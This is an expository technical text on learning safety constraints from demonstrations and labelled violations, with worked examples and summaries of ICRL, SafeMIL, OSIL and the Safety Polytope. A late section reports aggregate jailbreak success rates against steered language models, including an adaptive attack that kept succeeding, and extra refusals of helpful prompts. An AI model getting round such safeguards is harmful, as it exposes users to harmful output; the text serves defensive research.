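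A linear constraint, unlike a grid, can let us infer that a state is unsafe even if no demonstrator would have wanted to be there. Suppose we know only that (0.6, 0.4) is safe, that the hurried driver's ideal at (0.7, 0.5) is unsafe, and that one linear constraint separates them. Moving from the first point to the second raises the weighted sum above the threshold, and continuing in the same direction increases it further. So (0.9, 0.7) is also unsafe, although the driver would have liked it less than what he did.

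The conclusion depends on the assumed shape. If the true unsafe region has more pieces than the learner allows for, the program may report an unsafe state as certainly safe. Chou and colleagues point out that the data can't supply an upper limit on the number of pieces, because there may always be a part of the constraint that affected none of the demonstrations.

### The optimality conditions

A second approach doesn't generate any alternatives. It uses the slope of the demonstrator's goal at the point he chose. If he minimises D subject to w · f ≤ b, and both are smooth, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions hold at his best permitted point. They require a number λ, called a multiplier, such that

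∇D + λw = 0,  λ ≥ 0,  w · f ≤ b,  λ(w · f − b) = 0.

∇D lists the rates at which D changes with each feature. The first condition means that D falls fastest in the direction pointing straight at the boundary. The last condition means that either the demonstrator is exactly at the threshold or λ is zero.

For the hurried driver at (0.6, 0.4), ∇D is (−0.2, −0.2), so λw is (0.2, 0.2) and the two weights are equal. If we set both to 1, λ is 0.2. Since λ isn't zero, the driver is at the threshold, which must be 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, again matching the true rule.

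The comfortable driver is at his ideal, where ∇D is zero, so λ is also zero and w disappears from the first condition. The constraint is inactive for him, and any weights satisfy the conditions as long as the rule permits (0.4, 0.2). Only an active constraint, one that stops somebody from doing better, can be detected from the slope.

Real demonstrators meet the KKT conditions only approximately. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, choose the constraints that minimise the KKT residual, which measures how far the conditions are from holding. Because the conditions only concern small changes, the demonstrator doesn't need to have found the best trip overall. But the learner still has to know the demonstrator's goal, and assuming the wrong goal leads to the same false rules as before.

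When several constraints are active at once, the slope gives only their combined effect. The hurried driver's (0.2, 0.2) fits the single rule u + v ≤ 1, but it also fits the pair u ≤ 0.6 and v ≤ 0.4, with λ = 0.2 for each. Observing a driver with a different goal can settle which is right. Suppose a second driver, whose ideal is (0.4, 0.8), drives at (0.3, 0.7). He breaks v ≤ 0.4, so the pair is wrong. Any set of linear limits that explains both drivers must include u + v ≤ 1. Each limit that stops the first driver has to permit the second, so its weighted sum of u and v can't rise between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). Multiplied by their λ's, these sums add up to 0.2u + 0.2v, which has the same value at both points. If none of the sums can rise and their total doesn't change, none can fall either. Each sum is therefore equal at both points, which requires equal weights on u and v.

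### Maximum-entropy ICRL

Scobee and Sastry allow for a demonstrator who often does well but sometimes chooses badly. In their model, the probability of a permitted trajectory τ with total reward r(τ) is

P(τ) = exp(βr(τ)) / Z,

and the probability of a forbidden one is zero. The number β is larger for more reliable demonstrators, and Z is the sum of exp(βr(τ)) over all permitted trajectories. The model is known as maximum entropy because it makes behaviour as random as its average reward allows. It is exact only if actions have certain effects.

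The probability of a log of N independent trajectories is the product of their exp(βr(τ)) terms divided by Zᴺ. We know the rewards, so adding a constraint changes only Z, unless it forbids a logged trajectory and makes the whole product zero. The log is therefore most probable under the constraint that removes the most probability from other trajectories without forbidding any in the log.

Suppose that without constraints a driver would choose route A 60% of the time, B 38% and C 2%, and that the log has ten trips, all on B. The probability of this log is 0.38¹⁰, or about 6 in 100,000. If A is forbidden, B's share rises to 95% and the probability of the log to 60%, which is strong evidence that A is forbidden. Forbidding C as well raises the probability to 100%, even though ten trips without C would not be unusual if C were allowed.

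Scobee and Sastry recognise that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the most likely constraint always forbids everything that the demonstrators didn't do. Their algorithm therefore considers only constraints on a single state, action or feature. It adds them one at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stops when the next would barely improve the fit.

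They tested it on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. To avoid guessing the walkers' goal, they first learned a reward from recordings of people crossing the empty floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three free cells. In a simulated grid, it also missed a ban on a diagonal move, but that constraint was in effect inactive because hardly anyone would have chosen the move anyway.

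Checking constraints one by one is impractical when states are continuous. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, multiply exp(βr(τ)) by a function ζ(τ) between 0 and 1, which is near 0 for trajectories that the learner considers forbidden. They use a neural network for ζ. For a linear version, we can set ln ζ(τ) = −w · f(τ), where f(τ) is the vector of discounted feature sums for one trajectory. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is then

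L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ [βr(τᵢ) − w · f(τᵢ)] − ln Σ_τ exp(βr(τ) − w · f(τ)).

The derivative of the first part with respect to w is minus the experts' average features. The derivative of the second part is the average features of a policy that follows the model with the current weights. Writing π_E for the experts' policy and π_w for the learner's, we get

∇L = f(π_w) − f(π_E).

Each update compares the learner's feature expectations with the experts', raises the weight of any feature that the learner has more of, and retrains the learner under the new weights. The updates repeat until the learner's expectations match the experts'.

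In the example, a learner with the hurried driver's goal and zero weights drives at (0.7, 0.5). The expert is at (0.6, 0.4), so the difference is (0.1, 0.1) and both weights rise equally. If we set β to 1 and ignore randomness, the learner minimises D + w · f and reaches (0.6, 0.4) when w is (0.2, 0.2). The KKT conditions gave the same value for λw. The updates find a penalty of 0.2 per unit of speed excess or closeness, but they don't find the threshold, which is a limit on the sum of the two.

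The formula also explains why this version forbids whatever the experts didn't visit. Suppose every cell of a grid has its own feature. If the experts never enter a cell, their average for that feature is zero. The learner acts partly at random, so its average is above zero, and every update raises the cell's weight. Malik and colleagues counter this with an extra term that favours as few constraints as possible.

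### Several goals, one constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, address the same problem with experts who have different known rewards but obey the same constraint. In each round, their algorithm trains one policy per task under the current constraint. It then changes the constraint to whatever best separates these policies from the experts, summed over all tasks. For example, if a street that commuters never use is on a courier's route, forbidding it would penalise the courier.

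They tested this on ten tasks with different routes, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the ten also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls. The demonstrations came from a program trained with the true constraint, so the test doesn't show how well this works with human demonstrations.

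In a space with d dimensions, d tasks are enough to locate a flat boundary if they give us d independent points on it. This is why two drivers with different goals were enough in the example. If the constraint can assign a separate cost to every state-action pair, we need as many experts as there are pairs, and the constraint has to stop each expert from doing better. For Abbeel and Ng's grid, we would need 65,536 experts.

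Kim and colleagues regard this as unrealistic and offer a weaker guarantee. If old and new tasks come from the same distribution, the new policies will be nearly as safe as the experts on average, and the number of tasks required for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Because the guarantee is an average over tasks, a policy could still be dangerous on one of them.

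They also criticise CoCoRL for forcing the learner to replay what experts have already done. The earlier policy at (0.4, 0.3) shows that this criticism is too strong, but their own method can go beyond the demonstrated averages, provided that it is given every expert's reward.

### Is a penalty as good as a constraint?

The 0.2 in the example is a penalty, which lowers the reward for speeding and tailgating without forbidding either. If a penalty were enough, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could replace ICRL. Lindner and colleagues prove two negative results about this, using a problem with one state and two actions. We can picture a program that sends each car over one of two bridges, neither of which may take more than half of the cars. The only safe policy is to toss a coin for each car.

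The first result is that a reward inferred from a safe expert can make unsafe behaviour optimal. If tossing a coin to choose each car's bridge is optimal, both bridges must earn the same reward. Sending every car over the first bridge is then also optimal, but it breaks the rule.

The second result concerns two experts with different goals. One is indifferent between the bridges, and the other gains 1 for each car on the second bridge. Both toss coins because the rule requires it. The penalty would have to be equal on both bridges to explain the first expert's behavior and 1 higher on the second bridge to explain the other's, so no single penalty can explain both.

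Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually involves three nested searches, over cost functions c, multipliers λ and policies. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the search over λ is unnecessary if the learner may choose any positive multiple of any cost function, because λc is then just another cost function. For linear features, the paper proves that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with the known reward subtracted, also solves the ICRL problem. In tests on simulated control tasks, this simpler method did as well as earlier ICRL methods or better.

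Their theorem is about one given reward, so it doesn't contradict the second negative result. For the hurried driver, a penalty weight of 0.2 leads to the same behaviour as the rule. But if the new policy has a more impatient goal, with its ideal at (0.9, 0.9), the same weight leads it to drive at (0.8, 0.8), far over the limit. The rule would hold it at (0.5, 0.5), which would take a penalty weight of 0.8. Lindner and colleagues suspect this kind of mismatch in their own tests, where the penalties led to many more violations after a change of reward. Malik and colleagues found that ICRL and a method that adds a learned penalty to the reward did equally well on the original tasks, but the penalty failed completely when transferred to other agents or rewards.

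The first negative result applies to a single reward. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent, but this doesn't guarantee that every policy that is optimal under the penalty is safe. A CMDP solver that relies on a fixed multiplier has the same tie between the bridges, so the difficulty doesn't come from their method. A bonus for randomness would break the tie in favour of the coin toss.

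Kim and colleagues respond to the second result by saying that their method rescales the constraint for each task. This works for the two bridge experts, with a multiplier of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. But a third expert who gains 1 for each car on the first bridge would need a multiplier of −1 on the same cost function, which the method doesn't allow. The bridges have two limits, so they need two cost functions, each with its own multiplier.

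A learned penalty is therefore a reasonable substitute when the new policy has the same reward as the experts. If the reward is different, the learner should keep the weights but recompute the multiplier, which requires a threshold.

### Why several constraints can fit the same data

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling the weights and the threshold gives the same rule. Other constraints differ only in places that no expert visited or wanted to visit, so they predict the same behavior until somebody has a new goal. If the log contains only the hurried driver, both the single constraint u + v ≤ 1 and the pair u ≤ 0.6 and v ≤ 0.4 lead to (0.6, 0.4). For a new driver whose ideal is (0.3, 0.9), the single constraint gives (0.2, 0.8) and the pair gives (0.3, 0.4). If the pair is the true rule, a closeness of 0.8 is twice the limit.

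Kim and colleagues argue that recovering the exact constraint is a distraction in realistic problems. For a single task, they prove that a policy trained under their learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and is nearly as safe, even if the learned constraint isn't the true one. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. When they added random noise to the experts' actions, the algorithm didn't recover the true constraint exactly, but the new policy was as safe as the noisy expert and earned more reward. This may be enough for someone who only wants to improve on an existing controller at the same task.

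For a new job, someone has to choose how to treat the undecided region. Malik and colleagues prefer few constraints, which tends to leave the region permitted, while CoCoRL forbids everything outside the hull. The polytope method can report which states are undecided, so that a planner can avoid them or an engineer can look for more evidence. In the example, the engineer could impose both the sum and the pair, which is safe if either is the true rule. Both could stay in place until a driver like the one at (0.3, 0.7) shows that the pair is too strict.

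## What do labelled violations add?

The methods so far infer the forbidden behaviour from what careful drivers avoided. If a reviewer has labelled each driver safe or unsafe, the learner no longer needs to know what the drivers wanted. With a single linear constraint, the task becomes ordinary classification. The learner looks for a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) that contains the safe drivers and excludes the unsafe ones.

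### Fitting one half-space

Suppose reviewers marked the drivers at (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7) as safe and the driver at (0.7, 0.6) as unsafe. Many straight lines separate them. A common way to choose one is to minimise the hinge loss, which is positive for examples on the wrong side of the boundary and also for those on the right side but too close to it. For a margin κ, the loss is

max(0, κ + w · f − b) for a safe driver, and
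max(0, κ − w · f + b) for an unsafe driver.

The learner adds up these losses and a small penalty on the squared weights. Without the penalty, the margin would be meaningless, because doubling w and b doubles every difference w · f − b without moving the boundary.

Let κ be 0.2. For the loss to be zero, each safe driver's weighted sum must be at most b − 0.2, so the same holds for their midpoint, (0.5, 0.4). The unsafe driver's weighted sum must be at least b + 0.2. Each of his features is 0.2 higher than at the midpoint, so 0.2w₁ + 0.2w₂ ≥ 0.4, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are (1, 1). With these weights, b must be at least 1.1 for the safe drivers and at most 1.1 for the unsafe driver, so the fitted rule is u + v ≤ 1.1.

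The weights are right, but the threshold is 0.1 too high. With these weights, any threshold from 0.9 up to just below 1.3 fits all three labels equally well. The hinge loss places the threshold in the middle of that range only because of the margin. A cautious engineer could use 0.9 instead.

More labels narrow the range of possible thresholds only if they fall inside it. Adding an unsafe driver at (0.6, 0.45) would move the fitted threshold to 0.975, after rescaling the weights to 1, while adding one at (1, 1) would change nothing. Violations near the threshold therefore help the learner more than extreme ones.

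### Missed violations and false alarms

In a larger log, the labels usually overlap because reviewers make mistakes, averages are noisy and some relevant features are missing. No threshold then classifies every driver correctly. Suppose a log has 945 safe drivers and 55 unsafe ones, and the weights are already (1, 1). The errors might be as follows.

| Threshold on u + v | Safe drivers rejected (false alarms) | Unsafe drivers permitted (missed violations) |
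|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 245 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 35 |

If missed violations and false alarms count equally, 1.0 is the best of these thresholds, with 25 errors. Lowering it to 0.9 catches 8 more violations but causes 80 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed violation is more than 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it again to 0.8 is worthwhile only if a missed violation is more than 75 times as bad. The engineer can build the chosen ratio into the fit by multiplying the loss of every unsafe example by it.

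Changing the make-up of the training set has the same effect. Suppose the engineer balances the set by keeping all 55 unsafe drivers but only 55 randomly chosen safe ones. Relative to the safe ones, each unsafe driver now counts about 17 times as much as in the full log. A fit with equal weights on the two errors would then choose 0.9, although nobody decided that a missed violation is 17 times as bad as a false alarm.

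### More than one limit

Suppose the road also has a speed limit, u ≤ 0.85, and reviewers mark a driver at (0.95, 0) as unsafe. His sum is only 0.95, so the rule on u + v doesn't exclude him. The learner needs two half-spaces to learn both limits.

A safe driver must satisfy both constraints, so he adds a loss term to each. An unsafe driver has to violate only one, and his label doesn't show which. Requiring him to violate both would be a mistake, because the speed limit would then have to exclude the unsafe driver at (0.7, 0.6) but allow the faster, safe driver at (0.8, 0.1), which no upper limit on speed can do.

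The learner therefore needs a rule that assigns each unsafe example to one half-space, and it applies the unsafe loss only there. Chou and colleagues handled a similar choice with an integer program, which is too slow for large datasets. A faster rule is to assign each example to the half-space that it currently violates most. But nearly all the examples may then go to one half-space because of its starting position, leaving too few to fit the others. Fitting a single half-space is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also global, but with several half-spaces the result can depend on the starting weights.

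### One label for a whole trip

Reviewers often label a whole trip rather than each moment of it. If "unsafe" means that the trip's total cost exceeded a budget, the fit works as before, with the trip's feature totals as its point. If it means that something unsafe happened at some moment, averages are not enough, because they don't show individual moments. For example, the erratic driver spends half of each trip at (0.9, 0.7) and half at (0.1, 0.1), which averages to (0.5, 0.4).

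Multiple-instance learning handles labels of this kind by treating each trip as a bag of steps. A bag is unsafe if at least one of its steps is unsafe, and safe otherwise, so an unsafe label doesn't show which steps are unsafe. For a linear rule, the learner can apply the safe loss to every step of a safe trip, but the unsafe loss only to the step with the highest w · f in each unsafe trip.

Safe trips help identify which steps in an unsafe trip broke the rule. Suppose the log has safe trips with steps at (0, 0), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7), and the erratic driver's trip is unsafe. His calmer steps, at (0.1, 0.1), lie inside the triangle formed by the three safe steps, so any linear rule that permits those three permits his calmer steps too. The violation must therefore have occurred at (0.9, 0.7), where his other steps lie.

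A simpler approach is to copy the trip's label to every step, but this can make most of the labels wrong. If a ten-minute trip is labelled unsafe because of three unsafe seconds, the other 597 seconds are wrongly labelled unsafe.

### Learning from trips marked as bad

In many logs, people marked only some of the bad trajectories, such as those that ended in an accident, and left the rest unlabelled. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) use such a log for offline imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy logged actions without new trials. They call the marked trajectories non-preferred and assume these earned high reward but broke the constraints. The unlabelled trajectories are a mixture of good and bad, and the learner has no access to rewards or costs.

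In the basic version of SafeMIL, each bag contains K whole trajectories rather than single steps, all drawn from either the non-preferred set or the unlabelled one. If a proportion α of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, an unlabelled bag contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. With α = 0.1, this probability is 10% for a bag of one and almost 100% for a bag of 128, the size used in the main tests. If all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs, the non-preferred bag should then have the higher average cost. To save computation, the main tests used pieces of trajectories, 5 or 10 steps long, instead of whole ones. Some pieces of a non-preferred trajectory may be harmless, but if the bags are large enough, the non-preferred bag should still have the higher average cost.

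The learner gives each step a cost between 0 and 1, and scores a bag by the average discounted cost of the pieces in it. It adjusts the costs to raise

exp(S_N) / (exp(S_N) + exp(S_U)),

where S_N is the score of a non-preferred bag and S_U that of an unlabelled one. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the unlabelled trajectories, with exponentially less weight on those that have a high learned cost.

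SafeMIL's cost function is a neural network, but a linear version makes it easier to see what can be learned from such comparisons. If the cost is w · f, each update moves w in the direction of the non-preferred bag's average features minus the unlabelled bag's. Suppose these averages are (0.7, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4). The difference is (0.3, 0.2), so the learner will weight speed one and a half times as heavily as closeness, although the true weights are equal. The comparison also doesn't supply a threshold, which a constraint needs but imitation doesn't. All the pieces have the same length, so adding a constant to the cost of every step changes both scores equally.

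Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated robot tasks from a public benchmark, three with speed limits and three with hazards to avoid. For each task they used 50 non-preferred trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones. The table gives the average cost of the resulting policies minus that of a reference policy trained by COptiDICE with the true rewards and costs, so lower values are better.

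| Task | Plain imitation | Best alternative to SafeMIL | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circle, boundaries | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Goal, hazards | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Button, hazards | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

Burnwal and colleagues summarise this as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline. That number is a ratio of differences from the reference policy, so it would change with another reference. It also doesn't show the poor result on the circle task, where SafeMIL's excess cost was eight times that of the best alternative. Averages can also obscure bad runs. On the goal task, SafeMIL's excess cost was 5.6 on average but 40.7 in the worst fifth of runs.

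The experimenters made the problem easier than it would be in practice by using the true costs to select trajectories. They took the non-preferred trajectories from the highest-cost quarter and the safe ones from the lowest-cost quarter, leaving out the middle half, where the near misses would be.

Their next method, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), drops this division into two groups and allows the unlabelled trajectories to have any cost, provided that they earn high reward. A neural network computes features for each step, and a linear model turns these into a cost. Training makes the features of steps in the same trajectory similar, and makes non-preferred trajectories cost more than unlabelled ones. OSIL then predicts the long-term cost of the policy's actions, and trains the policy to imitate the log while keeping this prediction low. SafeMIL makes no such prediction because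 it only reweights the logged trajectories.

Over the same six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better than its best baseline, though the baselines did not include SafeMIL. *OSIL* (2026) also tested replacing the learned cost with the true one. This made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks. On the circle task the true cost gave better results, and on the other two tasks the learned cost kept the policy safe but led to less reward.

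OSIL depends on how well the marked trajectories represent the danger. On the circle task, its performance fell as the experimenters reduced the number of marked trajectories from 50 to 5. It also fell as they replaced more of the marked trajectories with random unlabelled ones, although OSIL still did better than the baselines with 20% replaced. OSIL and every other method tested failed when the marked set included trajectories that were unsuccessful but safe. So if a taxi company marks trips as bad both for tailgating and for arriving late, its log doesn't meet the method's assumptions.

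### Half-spaces inside a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Nobody has a short list of features like speed and closeness for harmful text, so Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, take the features from the model's hidden state. The hidden state is the list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes while processing the text. Their method, the Safety Polytope, does not change the model's weights.

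The method builds on the work of Lindner and colleagues, but computing a convex hull is impractical here. The standard algorithm's running time grows with the number of examples raised to half the number of dimensions, and two of the three models tested have 4,096 dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore fit half-spaces to labelled examples with the hinge loss. They assign each unsafe example to the half-space it violates most, then randomly reassign some examples among the half-spaces they violate, so that they aren't all assigned to the same one. Many half-spaces still ended up inactive. Fitting also loses the hull's guarantee of safety, since a text inside the fitted polytope can be harmful.

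A small trained layer first converts the hidden state into 16,384 features, most of them zero for any given text, and the half-spaces act on those features. The constraint is linear in the features but not in the hidden state. On Ministral-8B, attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time without this layer and 1.7% with it.

If a hidden state falls outside the polytope while the model is generating text, the program searches for a small change that moves it back inside, and the model continues from the new state. The search is approximate, so the new state may still violate some constraints.

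Chen and colleagues took the training data for their main tests from HarmBench, a benchmark of attempts to make models produce harmful answers. For each model, they trained on 80% of the prompts from the three most successful kinds of attack and tested on nine kinds. They copied each answer's label to all of its tokens, which has the drawback described above for trips. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether the models remained useful.

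| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

The averages hide a failure on Qwen2-1.5B. Eight kinds of attack succeeded less than 2% of the time after steering, but the ninth, which adapts to the model and was not in the training data, still succeeded every time. Chen and colleagues also report that Ministral-8B produced incoherent text under many attacks, so a failed attack doesn't always mean the model gave a sensible refusal.

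An ordinary neural network of the same size classified the test examples better than the polytope on all three models, for example 97.3% against 91.2% on Llama2-7B. But when the experimenters used the network to steer Ministral-8B, the attacks still succeeded about 41% of the time on average. High accuracy on recorded examples is apparently not enough when steering moves states to places those examples don't cover.

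### Do two half-spaces suffice?

The Safety Polytope needed about 20 to 30 half-spaces before its results levelled off. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) reduce this number by changing the features. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the hidden state from a few active features. They then group the unsafe examples into clusters and use each cluster's centre to initialise one half-space. The examples come from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that people labelled in 14 categories of harm. Each category has its own classifier.

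On Qwen3.5-9B, two half-spaces worked best in 12 of the 14 categories. The paper reports accuracies of 96–99%, although its table lists 94.9% for misinformation and no result for sexual content. The comparison with random starting weights, which needed 5 to 25 half-spaces, comes from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. On that model, the simplification sometimes reduced accuracy, as with child abuse, where it fell from 93.1% to 83.3%.

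Uehara and colleagues also tried curved boundaries, using cones with an adjustable angle that become half-spaces at 90 degrees. In a test with all categories together, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and half-spaces 94.0%. Part of this gap comes from scaling, because only the cones' weight vectors were normalised. Once a network has learned suitable features, a flat boundary is therefore only slightly less accurate on these data.

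### From curated sets to real traffic

All four papers used curated datasets, which contain far more violations than operating logs do. SafeMIL and OSIL used simulated benchmark trajectories chosen by their true cost, and the two language-model papers used prompts and answers that researchers had collected to study harm.

In the test with all categories together, where half of the examples were harmful, the half-spaces wrongly flagged 6.8% of the safe examples and missed 5.2% of the harmful ones. If these rates carried over to a service where one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the half-spaces would catch 948 of the 1,000 harmful answers in a million. They would also flag about 67,900 safe ones, so about one flagged answer in 73 would be harmful.

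A smaller test by Uehara and colleagues, with 482 prompts on Qwen2-1.5B, had a similar result. Adding the polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. If 1% of 100,000 requests were harmful, the polytope would block 17 more harmful requests and refuse about 7,100 more helpful ones.

The weights may still be useful on real traffic if the features mean the same thing there, but the engineer should reset the threshold using examples in their real proportions. This takes a lot of labelling because, if one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten harmful answers. Reviewing only the answers that the classifier flags or users report would find harmful examples faster, but it can't show how many were missed. If a moderator or safety driver stepped in, the log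 may also record a safe outcome for behaviour that was about to cause harm.

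## What goes wrong when a different policy uses the constraint?

A constraint that fits its log well can fail in three ways when engineers train a new policy under it. The learned boundary may be wrong in places where the logging policy seldom went. Even if the boundary is right, the engineers have to estimate the new policy's feature expectations from other drivers' trips, so they may conclude that an unsafe policy is safe. Finally, training for high reward tends to push the policy toward wherever the constraint is too lenient.

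### Small errors grow with distance

The commuters in the running example always have a speed excess u between 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose violations in their log let the learner estimate the highest safe closeness v to within 0.01 at each end of that range. The true limits are 0.8 at u = 0.2 and 0.7 at u = 0.3. If the learner's estimates are 0.79 and 0.71, the line through them permits v up to 0.31 at u = 0.8, where the true limit is 0.2. The error there is 0.11, so the rule allows u + v to reach 1.11 instead of 1. With the opposite errors in the estimates, the line would be too strict by the same amount.

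### Checking a policy with other people's trips

Suppose the rule u + v ≤ 1 is correct, and an engineer wants to know whether a new policy satisfies it on average. The logging policy is in heavy traffic, a hazardous state, 1% of the time. u + v is 1.6 in heavy traffic and 0.8 elsewhere, so its average over the log is 0.81. The new policy drives the same way in each kind of traffic but chooses busier roads, so it is in heavy traffic 20% of the time and its average is 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96. A policy that spent 30% of its time in heavy traffic would average 1.04 and break the rule, but an engineer who averaged the log would still get 0.81.

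Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each record in proportion to how much more often the new policy would produce it. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the weight as

ρ(s, a) = d_new(s, a) / d_log(s, a),

where the two d's are the discounted frequencies with which the new policy and the logging policy visit a state and action. The new policy's average cost equals the average over the log of each cost multiplied by its weight.

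A log of 10,000 samples holds about 100 hazardous ones, each with a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20. The other 9,900 have a weight of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The weighted average is 0.96, as it should be, but 1% of the samples now carry 20% of the total weight. A common measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size,

(Σρ)² / Σρ² = 10,000² / (100 × 20² + 9,900 × 0.81²) ≈ 2,150.

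So the log is roughly as informative as 2,150 samples from the new policy. This is a rule of thumb, because the formula ignores the costs. The formula gives too large a number when the costs are unusually high or low in the heavily weighted states, as they are here.

### From weights to a confidence bound

To see how far the estimate could be off, multiply each cost by its weight. The result is 32 for a hazardous sample and about 0.65 for any other. In another log of the same size, the number of hazardous samples would typically differ from 100 by about 10. Each extra one raises the average by (32 − 0.65)/10,000, or about 0.003, so the standard error is about 0.031. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper bound that holds with about 95% confidence:

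0.96 + 1.645 × 0.031 ≈ 1.01.

So the engineer can't certify this policy, even though it is safe. With 10,000 samples from the new policy, the bound would be below 0.97.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples makes the estimate more stable, because a surplus of hazardous samples then increases the denominator as well as the numerator. The standard error falls to 0.013 and the bound to 0.98, so the policy passes. This estimate has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. The log is still only as informative as about 620 samples from the new policy.

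These calculations, like Hong and colleagues' analysis, treat the samples as independent, but consecutive moments of one trip are not. If all 100 hazardous samples come from four traffic jams, the engineer has closer to four observations than to 100, and the true margin of error is much wider.

### Why long trips are harder

The example assumed the figure of 20%, but nobody has run the new policy, so the engineer has to calculate the weights from the log. In principle, this is simple for a whole trip. For each step, the engineer divides the new policy's probability of the recorded action by the logging policy's, then multiplies these ratios together to get the trip's weight. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same for both policies.

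An automatic system can record its own action probabilities, but for human drivers the engineer must estimate them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the logging probability is mathematically the same as the propensity in causal inference, which is the probability of a treatment given the patient's history. Hidden confounders cause the same problem in both settings.

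Suppose the logging policy chooses each of two actions with probability 50% at every step, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 60% and 40%. The ratio at each step is 1.2 or 0.8, and its average square is 0.5 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.04. Over T steps, the average squared weight is 1.04ᵀ, so n trips have an effective sample size of about n/1.04ᵀ. The table shows the result for 10,000 trips. The margin assumes that each trip's average cost has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is unrelated to its weight.

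| Steps per trip | Effective number of trips | Margin for a 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,756 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 198 | 0.035 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.25 |

At one decision per second, 200 steps is just over three minutes of driving. Each extra step requires 4% more trips to keep the margin the same. (With only four effective trips, even the margin of 0.25 is unreliable.)

The weights that Hong and colleagues use apply to a single state and action, so they don't multiply over the trip. But they depend on how often the new policy visits each state, which the learner has to estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the estimated cost will be wrong too, however long the log. Distribution correction estimation (DICE), the family of methods that includes *COptiDICE*, finds these weights by solving an optimisation problem on the log. According to *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement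 Learning* (2025), versions that simplify the optimisation with semi-gradients can't evaluate a policy properly, which makes their cost estimates unreliable. The paper proposes a correction.

### How an optimiser finds the mistakes

A 95% bound is meant for a policy that the engineer chose before looking at the estimates, but training compares many policies and keeps one that looks good. Suppose there are 100 candidates, all with a true average of 1.05, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.031. Each has about a 5% chance of appearing to satisfy the limit of 1, so the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If the engineer requires each candidate's upper bound to be below 1, the chance of accepting any of them falls to about 6%.

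*COptiDICE* takes this approach, constraining an upper bound on the cost because its experiments showed that constraining the estimated cost can lead to severe violations in the real environment. This loses some reward because it also rejects safe policies with uncertain costs, such as the one with an average of 0.96 and a bound of 1.01.

An upper bound on random error doesn't help if the learned boundary is in the wrong place. The commuters' simplest rule was v ≤ 0.75. An optimiser rewarded for speed and closeness will go to the worst point this rule permits, (1, 0.75), where the coordinates sum to 1.75.

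The same thing happens inside the training algorithm. Many algorithms use a critic, a learned function that predicts the total future reward or cost after an action. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) explain in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained to maximise a critic's predictions may favour unfamiliar actions whose reward the critic overestimates. A learner that can act in the environment corrects these predictions by trying the actions, but a learner with only a fixed log can't.

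### Concentrability

Concentrability is the assumption that the importance weights are bounded for every policy the learner might choose. Hong and colleagues require the square root of the average squared weight over the log to be at most some number C. In the heavy-traffic example, the average squared weight is 4.65, so C must be at least 2.16. The effective sample size is the number of samples divided by the average squared weight. An older analysis by Le and colleagues instead bounds the largest weight, which is 20 in the example.

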